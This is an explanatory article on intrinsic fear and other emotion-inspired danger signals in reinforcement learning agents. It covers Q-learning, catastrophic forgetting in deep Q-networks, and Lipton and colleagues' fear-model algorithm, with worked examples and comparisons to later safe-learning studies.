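# Intrinsic fear and emotion-inspired danger signals in artificial agents

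## Reinforcement learning and animal fear: the basic terms

Some artificial agents compute an internal signal that rises near danger and changes what they learn or do. Researchers often call this signal fear, after the animal emotion that inspired it. Most of this research is in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The best-known proposal, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to recognise situations that preceded past disasters and subtracts that network's output from the score.

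High-speed driving shows why such a signal is useful. Stachowicz and Levine (2024), in *RACER*, trained a real tenth-scale car to drive fast over rough ground, where a crash or rollover could damage the car, interrupt the learning and require a person to reset it. The fastest safe driving is at the limit of what the car and terrain allow, and a car that finds that limit by trial and error will sometimes exceed it. Their method gives extra weight to the worst outcomes the learner predicts. It reached final speeds more than 10% higher while cutting failures during training by more than half.

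Some robots can tolerate crashes while they learn. The small car in *FastRLAP* (2023) learned to drive fast in under 20 minutes of real practice and recovered from its collisions by itself. The interesting cases are those where crashing is not a tolerable way to learn.

### Learning the value of an action

An agent is a program or robot that observes a situation, chooses actions and receives rewards. The state is the situation as the agent observes it. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a simulated car whose state consists of collision-sensor readings and its current speed, nine numbers in all. The car has five actions, and its reward at each step equals its speed. Always driving at full speed fails, because the map includes corridors too narrow to turn through at that speed. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning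 means improving that rule.

The agent tries to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a car that earns 3 at every step for ever has a long-run value of 30. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets 1 − γ as the chance that everything ends at the next step. An agent that takes ten decisions a second with γ at 0.95 therefore looks about 20 steps, or two seconds, ahead. Discounting also reduces the weight of distant dangers. At the same γ, a 10-point penalty for a crash 20 steps away counts for only about 3.6 points now.

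Q-learning, the method on which intrinsic fear builds, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The estimate stands for the long-run value of taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step the agent compares its old estimate with a target:

target = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent then moves the old estimate towards the target by a fraction set by the learning rate. If the step ended the run, no further reward can follow, so the target is r alone.

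Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 3 metres a second and receives its speed as reward. In the "far" state it can still stop. In the "near" state it will hit the wall whether it holds its speed or brakes. The car has never crashed here, and its estimates of future reward are too high. In the far state, they are 22 for holding speed and 19 for braking. In the near state, they are 20 for holding speed and 18 for braking. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the car always takes the action with the higher estimate.

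On the first run, the car holds its speed in the far state. The target is 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, so the estimate moves halfway to the target, from 22 to 21.5. One step later, the car holds its speed again and hits the wall. The target is now 3, so the estimate for this second step drops from 20 to 11.5.

| | Far, hold | Far, brake | Near, hold | Near, brake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 22 | 19 | 20 | 18 | |
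| After run 1 | 21.5 | 19 | 11.5 | 18 | Crash |
| After run 2 | 20.35 | 19 | 11.5 | 10 | Crash |
| After run 3 | 16.85 | 19 | 7.25 | 10 | Crash |

On the fourth run the car brakes in time. It crashed three times first because each update carries the effect of a crash back only one step, and because the update uses the highest estimate among the near-state actions. After the first crash, the highest estimate was for braking, which the car had not yet tried so close to the wall. A separate penalty for crashing, however large, would not have prevented any of the three crashes. It would have lowered the near-state estimates further, but the far-state estimate would still not have fallen until both of them had.

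In practice, agents also take a random action occasionally to learn about options they currently rate low. Q-learning with a table of estimates provably converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely and the learning rate shrinks suitably. The first condition is a problem for a robot because some of those actions end in a crash.

### From a table to a network

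A table works for two states and two actions, but not for camera images. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained agents on seven video games from the screen image alone. Each input was a stack of four grey-scale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Almost no such input occurs twice, so a table with one row per input would stay nearly empty, and the agent could not apply what it learned for one screen to another that differed by a pixel.

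Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), that takes the screen as input and outputs one estimate for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the Q-learning target. Because the same network produces both the estimate and the target, they computed the target with fixed weights from the previous iteration.

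A network generalises because adjusting its estimate for one state also shifts its estimates for similar states, so a car that has hit one wall can come to rate other walls lower too. But later training can also spoil what the network learned earlier, which doesn't happen in a table because each entry is separate. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) presents a method designed to counter this failure.

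A DQN stores past steps in a replay buffer, each recorded as state, action, reward and next state. It trains on random samples from the buffer, so it can learn from the same step more than once. With replay, the car would have avoided its third crash. After the second run, the buffer already holds the step from the far state to the near one. Training on that step again gives a target of 3 + 0.9 × 11.5 = 13.35 and lowers the far-state estimate to 16.85, below the 19 for braking, without any more driving.

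Random sampling also makes the training examples more varied by mixing old and new steps. Consecutive moments in a game look much alike, so a network that trains on them in order gets long runs of near-identical examples. If the current policy mostly moves left, those examples mostly come from the left side of the screen.

The buffer is finite, though. Mnih and colleagues trained for 10 million frames and kept the most recent million. New steps overwrote the oldest ones regardless of importance, so a rare, damaging mistake stayed in the buffer no longer than uneventful play.

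### Penalties, shaping and intrinsic reward

The obvious way to discourage crashes is to reduce the agent's reward for each one, though whether that helps depends a good deal on the set-up. In the Atari experiments, the size of the penalty could hardly have mattered. Mnih and colleagues set every negative reward to −1 during training, so a penalty of 100 would have counted the same as a penalty of 1. They did this so that the same settings would suit all the games.

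A penalty can also make an agent timid. Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, blame explicit penalties for overcautious driving and trained their racing car without a collision penalty. A crash ended the run and with it all future reward, as in the example of the wall. The car lapped 12% faster than a human demonstration on tracks it had not trained on, but it had more than 15,000 collisions during training. Those happened in a simulator and did no damage, but a method that needs so many collisions does not help a robot that has to learn in the real world.

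In reward shaping, a designer guides the agent by adding rewards or penalties along the way instead of waiting for the crash. The agent learns from r + F, where r is the original reward and F is the added term. Shaping can backfire. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a small reward for touching the ball and learns to tap it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

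One form of shaping avoids this problem. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. When the discounted terms are added up over a whole run, all the Φ values cancel except the starting state's (with Φ set to zero at the end of the run), so every policy gets the same constant. The footballer gains reward when it reaches the ball and loses that gain when it leaves. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) reserves the name potential-based reward shaping for this form and notes that other authors use "reward shaping" for any change to the reward. The broader sense is more useful here, because a penalty for being near danger does not generally have the potential-based form. Such a penalty can change which policy is best, and sometimes the designer intends that.

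There is some direct evidence that a graded signal keeps agents away from danger more reliably than a larger penalty does. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), agents had to steer past pillars. Raising the collision penalty to 25 and then 50 times its usual size widened the gap they left only partly and unreliably. A shaping term based on nearness to the pillars produced a safety margin in every training run. The comparison covers only two penalty sizes, and the agents learned by a method that adjusts the policy directly, not by Q-learning. The result still makes sense, because a nearness term gives the agent feedback at every step, before any collision has triggered a penalty.

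In that experiment, the designers wrote the nearness term themselves. An agent can also generate the extra signal from its own experience, and the signal is then usually called an intrinsic reward. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) defines ordinary rewards as those the environment supplies and intrinsic rewards as those produced by the agent's internal world model, its learned picture of how things work. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, use a slightly different distinction. They call a reward extrinsic if it depends on something in the environment, such as food, and intrinsic if it derives only from the agent's history and model, as curiosity does. A learned fear of walls is hard to classify in their scheme because the agent computes it, but it is about something in the environment.

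Curiosity is the standard example of an intrinsic reward. A novelty bonus is large for actions the agent has rarely tried in a given state, so it draws the agent towards the unfamiliar. A danger penalty pushes the agent away from states that resemble those that came before past harm. Both can apply at once. In a racing task, an untried line through a corner earns the novelty bonus but may also incur the danger penalty because it runs close to the barrier. A novelty bonus should fade with repeated visits, whereas a danger penalty has to last through long periods in which the agent stays away from the danger.

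### Fear in animals

The animal research behind the name rests largely on fear conditioning. An experimenter presents a neutral cue, such as a tone, and follows it with something harmful, usually a mild electric shock. After some pairings, the tone alone causes a response it did not cause before, called the conditioned response. Rats freeze, startle more strongly at a sudden noise and show changes in heart rate. In humans, researchers often measure how well the skin conducts electricity. The procedure works in species from snails to people.

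If the tone then keeps coming without the shock, the response declines. That decline is extinction.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a simple learning rule that psychologists devised for conditioning experiments, reproduces both curves. It moves the strength of a prediction towards what happened. The update is the same kind as in the wall example, with γ set to 0 and no choice of action. If the shock is scored as 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, three pairings raise the prediction from 0 to 0.875. Three tones without a shock then lower it to about 0.11.

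In conditioning, an animal learns to expect harm but cannot prevent it, whereas in avoidance learning it can. In a common version, a rat hears the tone and has a few seconds to run through an opening into the other half of its box. If it runs in time, it gets no shock. If it runs only after the shock has begun, the behavior is called escape. An animal can also avoid harm by holding still, as when a rat stays on a raised platform because the floor around it carries a current. Conditioning thus resembles the part of reinforcement learning that makes predictions, and avoidance resembles the part that chooses actions.

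The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain's temporal lobe, is one important site for fear learning. In the 1950s Lawrence Weiskrantz found that monkeys with damage to it failed to learn to avoid a shock that intact monkeys learned to avoid. Later experiments showed that damage before conditioning prevents the fear response from forming and damage afterwards abolishes it. The amygdala works with other brain regions, and *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* groups it with the hippocampus, whose functions include memory for places, and the frontal lobe, which can reduce fear.

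Psychologists' definitions of emotion often include a subjective feeling, along with arousal of the brain and body and a readiness to act. Nothing in an agent's fear signal corresponds to the feeling. Moerland and colleagues tie agent emotions to features of the decision problem, such as estimated values and expected next states. In this literature, "fear" names a computed quantity, such as an estimated probability of 0.8 that a crash will follow within a few steps, and implies nothing about whether the agent feels anything.

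## Why deep reinforcement learners return to disasters they have met before

A deep Q-network can learn to avoid a crash, act safely for a long time and then start crashing in the same way again. Lipton and colleagues described this pattern in a 2016 paper, revised in 2018, and named it the Sisyphean curse, after the king in Greek myth who had to roll the same boulder uphill for ever. Such a crash is a catastrophe state, which a good policy should enter rarely or never.

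A deep reinforcement learner can return to old disasters because learning to avoid them removes them from its training data. At first the agent crashes often, so its replay buffer holds many crashes, and training lowers the estimated value of the actions that led to them. The agent then avoids those actions, and uneventful steps gradually replace the crashes in the buffer. A car that makes ten decisions a second overwrites a buffer of a million steps in about 28 hours, after which no old crashes remain. Further training on safe driving can shift the network's estimates for states near the wall, and the buffer has no crashes left to correct them. If the estimate for holding speed there rises above the estimate for braking, the car crashes, new crashes enter the buffer and the cycle starts again.

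A buffer that never discards anything only slows this down. Suppose 1,000 of the agent's first 100,000 steps end in a crash. Crashes then make up 1% of its stored experience, but only about 0.01% after ten million more steps without a crash. Lipton and colleagues argue that the share of crashes approaches zero whether the agent trains on its latest steps, on a recent window or on its whole past. When a network loses what it learned earlier once examples of it become rare, this is called catastrophic forgetting.

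### Why a table escapes and a penalty does not help

The difference between a table and a network shows up in a single update. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, write f(x) for a network's estimate at input x. When the network trains on a different input, xₜ, its estimate at x changes by approximately

−α · L′ · ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(xₜ)⟩

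Here α is the learning rate and L′ grows with the size of the error at xₜ. The last term is a dot product that measures how much the estimates at x and xₜ depend on the same weights. A table stores each estimate separately, so the product is zero unless x and xₜ are the same. A car using a table could avoid the wall for years, and its low estimate for hitting the wall would not change.

In a network, many states share the same weights. In the simplest case, the estimate equals one weight times the agent's position. An update that raises the estimate by 1 at position 0.9 then also raises it by 1.1 at position 0.99, regardless of what the agent had learned there. Larger networks behave less simply but have the same problem. Lan and colleagues trained a network of ReLU units, a standard component, to reproduce a sine curve and then changed the correct value at a single point. The network learned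 the new value, but its output changed along the whole curve.

A larger penalty for crashing does not solve this problem. The penalty is attached to the crash examples, so it has no effect once the network stops training on them. Before then, it lowers the estimates further, which may delay the next crash. But it also increases the error, which by the formula above causes larger shifts in the estimates for every state that shares weights with the crash, including safe ones.

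### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to show the failure in a very simple setting. A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right. The state is a single number s, the player's position between 0 and 1, and each run starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. The player can only step left (a = −1) or right (a = +1), and the next position is

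s′ = s + 0.01a + η

where η is random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, as large as the step itself. The reward at each step equals s, so it pays to be high on the hill. A player who goes above 1 or below 0 falls off, and the run ends.

The solution is to move right when the player's position is below some threshold and left when it is above. The threshold must be some distance from the edge, because at 0.99 a step to the right ends in a fall half the time and a step to the left about 2% of the time. A player who always moves right from the middle of the hill reaches the edge in about 50 steps, for a total reward of about 37. A player who hovers around 0.9 earns the same reward in about 41 steps and can keep earning more.

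The DQN, a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units, quickly found a nearly optimal threshold. As training continued, it swung between a sensible threshold and a policy of moving right from every position. All the networks settled at a constant rate of falls per step, which more training did not reduce.

A successful agent almost never sees the edge, and the game is simple enough to calculate how rarely. Leaving exploratory moves aside, a policy that turns back at 0.9 takes the player above 0.97 on only about three steps in a million. In nearly everything the agent does see, reward rises with height, and a network that extends this trend to the edge will rate moving right highly there too. That is probably why the policy collapsed toward moving right.

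Cart-Pole is an older and more widely used test. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. It observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It earns a reward of 1 for every step in which the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen. It fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either end. A perfect policy never fails, but the DQN again settled at a constant failure rate and typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times during training.

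A constant failure rate could have causes other than forgetting. Q-learning computes its target as if the agent will take the best next action, even when it will not, and this mismatch can make a network's learning unstable. Lipton and colleagues trained a variant whose target averages over the actions the policy would actually take, and the failures continued. Random exploratory actions could also cause failures, but in *Trial without Error* (2017), where human overseers blocked an agent's catastrophic actions in the game Pong, the rate at which the agent attempted them fell only when the experimenters set the learning rate to zero. This suggests that continued learning was the cause.

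### Keeping the old examples

If crashes disappear from the training data, one could store them and train on them more often. Lipton and colleagues found that methods that preferentially sampled failures did no better than the plain DQN, and they proposed intrinsic fear instead.

Other researchers have also had mixed results from favouring striking memories. *Replay in Deep Learning* (2021), a review, describes tests in which choosing experiences by the size of the prediction error or of the reward did little to prevent forgetting. Choosing them to match the overall distribution of experience, or to cover the range of states, worked about as well as an unlimited buffer. For rare disasters, covering the range of states looks like the better choice, because a buffer that matches the distribution keeps fewer crashes as they become a smaller share of experience. Liu (2017), in *The Effects of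 Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simple mathematical model of Q-learning with replay and found that both too much and too little memory slow learning, and that prioritising some experiences can do harm.

A buffer that still holds the relevant examples protects what the agent has learned. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated cars on four parking layouts in turn, for 500,000 steps each. The first had perpendicular spaces, and the others had spaces at different angles. One of their algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), used a buffer of a million steps. It kept its skill at perpendicular parking well after the layout changed and began to lose it around step 1.25 million, by which time new data had overwritten half of the perpendicular examples.

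Smaller buffers expose the forgetting sooner. Lan and colleagues ran DQNs on four simple control tasks and games with buffers holding 32 to 10,000 steps, and networks with standard units scored much lower as the buffer shrank. They then replaced those units with "elephant" units, whose output is a bell-shaped curve that is flat and close to zero away from its centre. An update then mostly changes the estimates for similar inputs, and scores stayed high even with small buffers. The new units also raised average scores on ten Atari games with a million-step buffer, so a large buffer had not removed the interference completely. However, the best width of the bell varied about twelvefold between two of the games. High scores also do not show that an agent has stopped repeating rare disasters.

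Storage need not be the limit, since *Endpoint Replay* (2026) matched a much larger buffer in a pinball game with one fiftieth of the space. But even keeping every example may not be enough if one network cannot fit them all. In *Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity* (2021), a single DQN learned 27 versions of Cart-Pole in sequence. A buffer of two million steps, large enough to include every version, made no clear difference, and neither did reorganising it.

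### Forgetting in newer systems

Some newer algorithms forget faster than a DQN because they do not reuse old experience. In the parking study, Nolle and colleagues also tested Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which discards its data after each round of updates, and Drama, which trains a PPO agent inside a learned world model. Both lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after the layout first changed. When the layouts alternated at random, all three algorithms did about as well as when they trained on each layout alone. The networks could therefore hold all four skills, and the order of the data caused the loss.

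Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to learn new things without losing old ones. One of its standard methods, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates which weights mattered for earlier tasks and penalises changes to them. Adding EWC to PPO in the parking study improved the score only slightly, from −0.90 to −0.76 at best, on a scale where −1 means a complete loss of earlier skills.

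In these tests the experimenters changed the task, whereas in Adventure Seeker the task stayed the same and the agent's own behavior changed the data. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this second kind of forgetting in a DQN as it learned Cart-Pole. They copied the agent, let each copy go on learning for some simulated steps, and checked how far its predictions drifted from the original's. Forgetting rose and fell with the network's training error. In their simpler tests outside reinforcement learning, training was most efficient with a moderate amount of forgetting. That result concerns average performance, though, and a moderate amount can still be too much if the agent forgets a rare crash.

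*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in language models that learn by reinforcement from a fixed set of problems. The researchers collected the better answers from these training runs and used them to train fresh copies of the models, either in the original order or shuffled. For one model on programming problems, the copy trained in the original order finished an average of 12.4 percentage points below its best earlier success rate on each problem, compared with 4.3 points for the shuffled copy. Both copies trained on the same answers, so the difference came from the order alone. Replaying past correct answers during reinforcement learning reduced these losses in seven of eight settings.

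That success may not carry over to crashes. Stored successes are especially valuable to a language model because, if it forgets how to solve a problem, it may never again produce a correct answer to learn from. An agent that forgets a crash, however, soon crashes again, which gives it new examples.

Agents trained with methods built for safety can also forget. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained a simulated running robot to stay below about 3.2 metres a second. Every million steps they removed or restored one of its legs, but the speed limit never changed. In the table, forgetting is the drop in reward when the robot returns to an earlier condition, as a fraction of the reward it had gained by learning. Cost is the number of breaches of the speed limit.

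| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| Constrained policy optimization (CPO) | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| PPO with experience replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

CPO, which limits expected breaches in each update, broke the speed limit far less than PPO but forgot more than twice as much. Replay reduced forgetting but left the robot so slow that it had little chance to break the limit, and it ran out of memory in the study's two other environments. Safe EWC, which combines EWC with a penalty for each breach, did best on this robot when all three measures are considered together.

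Coursey and colleagues also gave a robot arm a series of tasks to do without tipping over a coffee mug. When the task changed from a faucet to a button, the arm trained with CPO suddenly broke the mug rule more often. It did so again when it returned to the button task, although the rule never changed. Safe EWC avoided these spikes, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, against 85% for CPO, so its safety may be due in large part to how little it did.

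## The intrinsic fear algorithm and its tests

Intrinsic fear keeps the record of past disasters outside the Q-network. Lipton and colleagues train a second network, the fear model, to estimate how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. The fear model learns from its own store of examples, which safe behavior does not dilute. Its output lowers the estimated value of actions that lead towards danger, so an agent that strays near a disaster can turn back without repeating it. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a child who learns not to run with a knife from a parent's scolding, before anyone gets hurt.

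The method assumes that the agent can recognise a catastrophe once it has happened and that a good policy rarely comes within a few steps of one. It does not require anyone to describe the dangerous states in advance. It suits problems where a catastrophe can follow only from certain states. For example, a car cannot run someone over in the next second if nobody is nearby. Lipton and colleagues accept that the method might fail if a single action could cause a catastrophe from any state, because the agent would have no safe distance to keep.

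They were thinking of tasks in which the reward keeps rising until just before the disaster. Their example is a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave, which encourages it to press harder and tilt the blade more steeply.

### How the fear model learns

The algorithm stores each step in the ordinary replay buffer. It also sorts a run's states into two other buffers when the run ends in a catastrophe. The last few states, up to a number called the fear radius, go into a danger buffer, and all earlier states go into a safe buffer. If a car crashes after 12 steps and the fear radius is 5, states 8 to 12 count as danger states and states 1 to 7 as safe. If the run was shorter than the radius, every state goes into the danger buffer.

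This sorting does not identify the actual mistake, which can be hard to locate. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a chain of states in which every available action leads one step closer to disaster. The mistake is the action that took the agent into the chain, which may have happened many steps earlier. A fixed radius avoids the search for that action, but it marks as dangerous some states from which the agent could no longer escape and perhaps others that were harmless. The labels also depend on how well the agent was driving at the time, because a state counts as dangerous if this agent crashed soon after it, even if a better driver would have recovered.

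After every step, the algorithm updates the fear model once. It draws half of the training examples from the danger buffer, labeled 1, and half from the safe buffer, labeled 0. Examples from crashes therefore remain half of the fear model's training data, however rare crashes become. The published algorithm adds to these buffers only after a catastrophe and has no rule for discarding anything from them, so once the agent stops crashing, the fear model keeps training on the same examples.

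A state can end up in both buffers because it may come four steps before a crash in one run and thirty steps before one in another. The fear model learns a value between 0 and 1 for such a state. These intermediate values were useful on Cart-Pole.

### The penalty in the learning target

The fear model's output F changes the target for Q-learning:

target = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − λ·F(s′)

The fear factor λ sets how heavily fear counts against reward. If the next state s′ is a catastrophe, the run ends and the target is r − λ.

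The target in Lipton and colleagues' paper omits the discount factor γ. This is almost certainly a slip, since their description of ordinary Q-learning includes it. Without discounting, a player who never falls off the hill in Adventure Seeker would collect unlimited reward, and the estimates would have no finite value to converge to.

Suppose the car in the earlier example starts with the same estimates and settings but has already crashed into other walls, so the fear model gives the near state a value of 0.8. If λ is 10, the extra term adds a penalty of 8 for stepping from the far state to the near one.

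| First run | Old estimate | Target without fear | New estimate | Target with fear | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far, hold | 22 | 21 | 21.5 | 13 | 17.5 |
| Near, hold | 20 | 3 | 11.5 | −7 | 6.5 |

With fear, a single update lowers the estimate for holding speed in the far state below 19, the estimate for braking. The car is already too close to avoid the wall on this run, but it brakes on the next one. It crashes once, while the plain learner crashed three times. The number of crashes depends on λ. The car would crash twice with λ at 5 and three times with λ at 1, as it did without fear.

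The algorithm recomputes the penalty each time it trains on a stored step, so a step into a danger state recorded before the fear model had learned anything still brings the full penalty later. The agent also learns from a step into a danger state even if no crash follows.

That last property probably explains much of why the agent doesn't forget the lesson. On the hill in Adventure Seeker, a player who turns back at 0.9 almost never reaches the edge, but goes above 0.95 about fifty times as often as above 0.97. If the fear model marks everything above 0.95 as dangerous, the agent is reminded of the danger about fifty times as often, without having to fall.

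### Phasing in the fear

A large fear radius causes problems at the start of training. In Cart-Pole, an untrained agent drops the pole in fewer than 20 steps, so with a radius of 20, every state it has seen goes into the danger buffer and the fear model predicts danger everywhere. When Lipton and colleagues applied full-strength fear under these conditions, training diverged.

Their remedy was to increase the fear factor gradually. At step t the algorithm uses

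λₜ = min(λ, λ·t/k)

where k is the number of steps until fear reaches full strength. On Cart-Pole k was one million, so after 250,000 steps fear counted for a quarter of its final weight. By then the agent has usually had some longer runs, and the safe buffer has something in it. On Adventure Seeker, where early runs are longer than the radius, k was only 1,000.

### Results on Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

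For these two games, Lipton and colleagues gave the fear model the same architecture as the DQN and averaged the results over five training sessions.

The Adventure Seeker experiments used a fear radius of 5 and a λ of 40. Five steps to the right cover about 0.05, so most of the danger states at the upper end lie in the last twentieth of the hill. A step earns at most 1, so entering a state that the fear model rates at 1 cancels the reward from more than 40 steps at a height of 0.9. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs and did not fall again during training, although noise in the game meant that a fall was always possible. The plain DQN kept falling.

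In the study's strongest result, the plain DQN and the agents with intrinsic fear both found the solution, but only the agents with intrinsic fear kept it.

Cart-Pole needed more adjustment. With a radius of 5, the agent in some training sessions kept the pole up for millions of steps and failed only a few hundred times in all, compared with thousands of times for a typical DQN. Other sessions went badly. Lipton and colleagues found that the fear model's output in those sessions rose above 0.5 for exactly the five moves before each failure, when the pole was already too far over to save. The penalty therefore applied only when no action could prevent failure, so the agent could not learn from it which action to prefer.

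In the good sessions, the fear model often output values between 0.1 and 0.5, and the researchers suspected that these values gave the agent a more informative signal. They therefore widened the fear radius to 20 so that more states would appear in both buffers. With this setting, the agents with intrinsic fear failed far less often than the plain DQN.

The adjustment makes sense, but the experimenters chose the radius after watching the method fail on the same game. A new task would need similar tuning, and testing each unsuccessful radius on a real robot would cause some crashes.

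### Results on Atari games

Lipton and colleagues also tested the algorithm on three Atari games, with a radius of 5 and λ of 0.5, and averaged the results over three training sessions. In Seaquest, the player swims underwater, shoots fish for points, and dies after touching a fish or running out of oxygen. In Asteroids, the player pilots a ship and shoots drifting rocks while avoiding collisions with them. In Freeway, the player scores only when a chicken reaches the other side of a busy road. The researchers treated each lost life as a catastrophe.

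| Game | Fear radius | λ | Result compared with the plain DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 5 | 40 | Falls stopped within 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | 20 | not given | Far fewer failures |
| Seaquest | 5 | 0.5 | Much higher score, similar rate of deaths |
| Asteroids | 5 | 0.5 | Higher score |
| Freeway | 5 | 0.5 | Learned to score, while the DQN earned nothing |

In Seaquest, agents died about as often with intrinsic fear as without it, which is awkward for a method meant to prevent disasters. They seemed to die less often early in training, and Lipton and colleagues suggest that they later accepted more deaths in exchange for more points. The small fear factor would allow such a trade. If the experimenters capped each reward at 1, as Mnih and colleagues did, the penalty for entering a state with a danger rating of 1 was only half the reward for hitting a fish.

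The radius may also have been too short to prevent deaths from running out of oxygen. The agent can dodge a fish in a few steps, but five steps before the oxygen runs out may be too late to reach the surface. That would be the same failure as on Cart-Pole. This is a guess, because the study did not vary the radius on Seaquest or separate the deaths by cause.

Intrinsic fear's advantage over the plain DQN was largest on Freeway, but this result gives the least evidence about forgetting. The plain DQN never scored in the time the experimenters allowed, so it hadn't learned a skill that it could then forget. Intrinsic fear must have helped in some other way, most likely by giving the agent feedback about cars long before it completed a crossing. Fear alone doesn't explain why the agent crossed, since the chicken could avoid danger by staying on the kerb. Presumably an agent that had learned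 to dodge traffic was more likely to reach the far side by chance, and then learned to cross from the reward. A plain DQN might also have learned this with more training time.

### What the comparisons leave open

Unlike a plain DQN, an agent with intrinsic fear has a lasting store of dangerous states, a warning several steps before a crash, and an explicit penalty of λ for the crash itself. Its target for a catastrophe is r − λ, while the plain DQN's is r. On Adventure Seeker the penalty is 40, and no step earns more than 1. Lipton and colleagues did not compare their method with a DQN that received the same crash penalty but had no fear model.

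Evidence from other work suggests that the crash penalty alone would not have been enough. In *Trial without Error*, one Pong agent was penalised for each catastrophic action after the human overseer stopped blocking them. It learned to avoid most of these actions, but their rate levelled off above zero. The game and learning algorithm were different, so this result does not replace the missing comparison. Later designs also combine a fear signal with a crash penalty. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, weights a predicted fear signal by λ and gives unsafe final steps a large negative target.

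It is harder to tell whether the gains come from remembering danger or from the extra knowledge that the designer supplies. The designer specifies which events count as catastrophes, how many steps of warning are useful and how much fear should weigh against reward, and the plain DQN gets none of this information. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the fear radius encodes prior knowledge of the problem, but argue that this knowledge is easy to obtain and express, since a single number replaces a description of a large and complicated set of states. That is a fair practical defence of the method, but it doesn't explain why the method works.

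A nearness penalty can help without any memory of crashes, as the hand-written one in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* did. The Freeway results also suggest this. The Adventure Seeker results suggest that memory helps, because the DQN had already found the solution and then lost it, but the warning zone and the lasting buffers were tested only together there.

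Some simple experiments could separate them. One is to train the fear model only on recent experience, so that it forgets along with the DQN, and see whether the falls return. Others are to freeze a fear model early in training, or to replace it with a fixed penalty above 0.95 on the hill. If the fixed penalty stopped the falls just as well, the fear model would be contributing by discovering the danger zone, which is still valuable when nobody can specify the zone by hand.

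### Tests of the radius and the fear factor

Other researchers have tested parts of the idea with different algorithms and tasks. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used a predicted probability of catastrophe as a penalty, much as intrinsic fear does. Their study did not replicate the original experiments, because its four prediction networks learned from human labels and its system could also replace actions that looked dangerous. But they varied the penalty separately, which shows how sensitive such a method is to its settings.

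In the PuckWorld task, a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area in the middle. It gains 100 for reaching the target and loses 100 for entering the area. The fear penalty is the predicted probability of catastrophe multiplied by a small factor, or by a much larger one once the probability passes a chosen cut-off. Raising the larger factor reduced the number of catastrophes but made the task harder to learn. Lowering the cut-off widened the heavily penalised region and slowed learning, and beyond a certain point it prevented no further catastrophes. Without the fear penalty, the puck's scores varied more between training sessions and it did not reach the best policy.

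PuckWorld also supports the explanation for the short-radius failures on Cart-Pole. Xu and colleagues built one version in which the puck can stop at once and another in which it needs about 13 steps to stop from full speed. They adapted the blocking method from *Trial without Error*, which judges only the immediate action, and it prevented catastrophes in the first version but not the second. Their own system simulated several steps ahead and worked in both. Once it simulated enough steps for the puck to stop in time, adding more made little difference. A sensible lower limit for the fear radius is therefore the time the agent needs to avoid a catastrophe. An engineer can often estimate this for a vehicle, but less easily for a game like Seaquest.

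### Tests of memory alone

Lipton and colleagues tried showing the agent its old disasters more often, but this did not help, which suggests that lasting memory is not all that matters.

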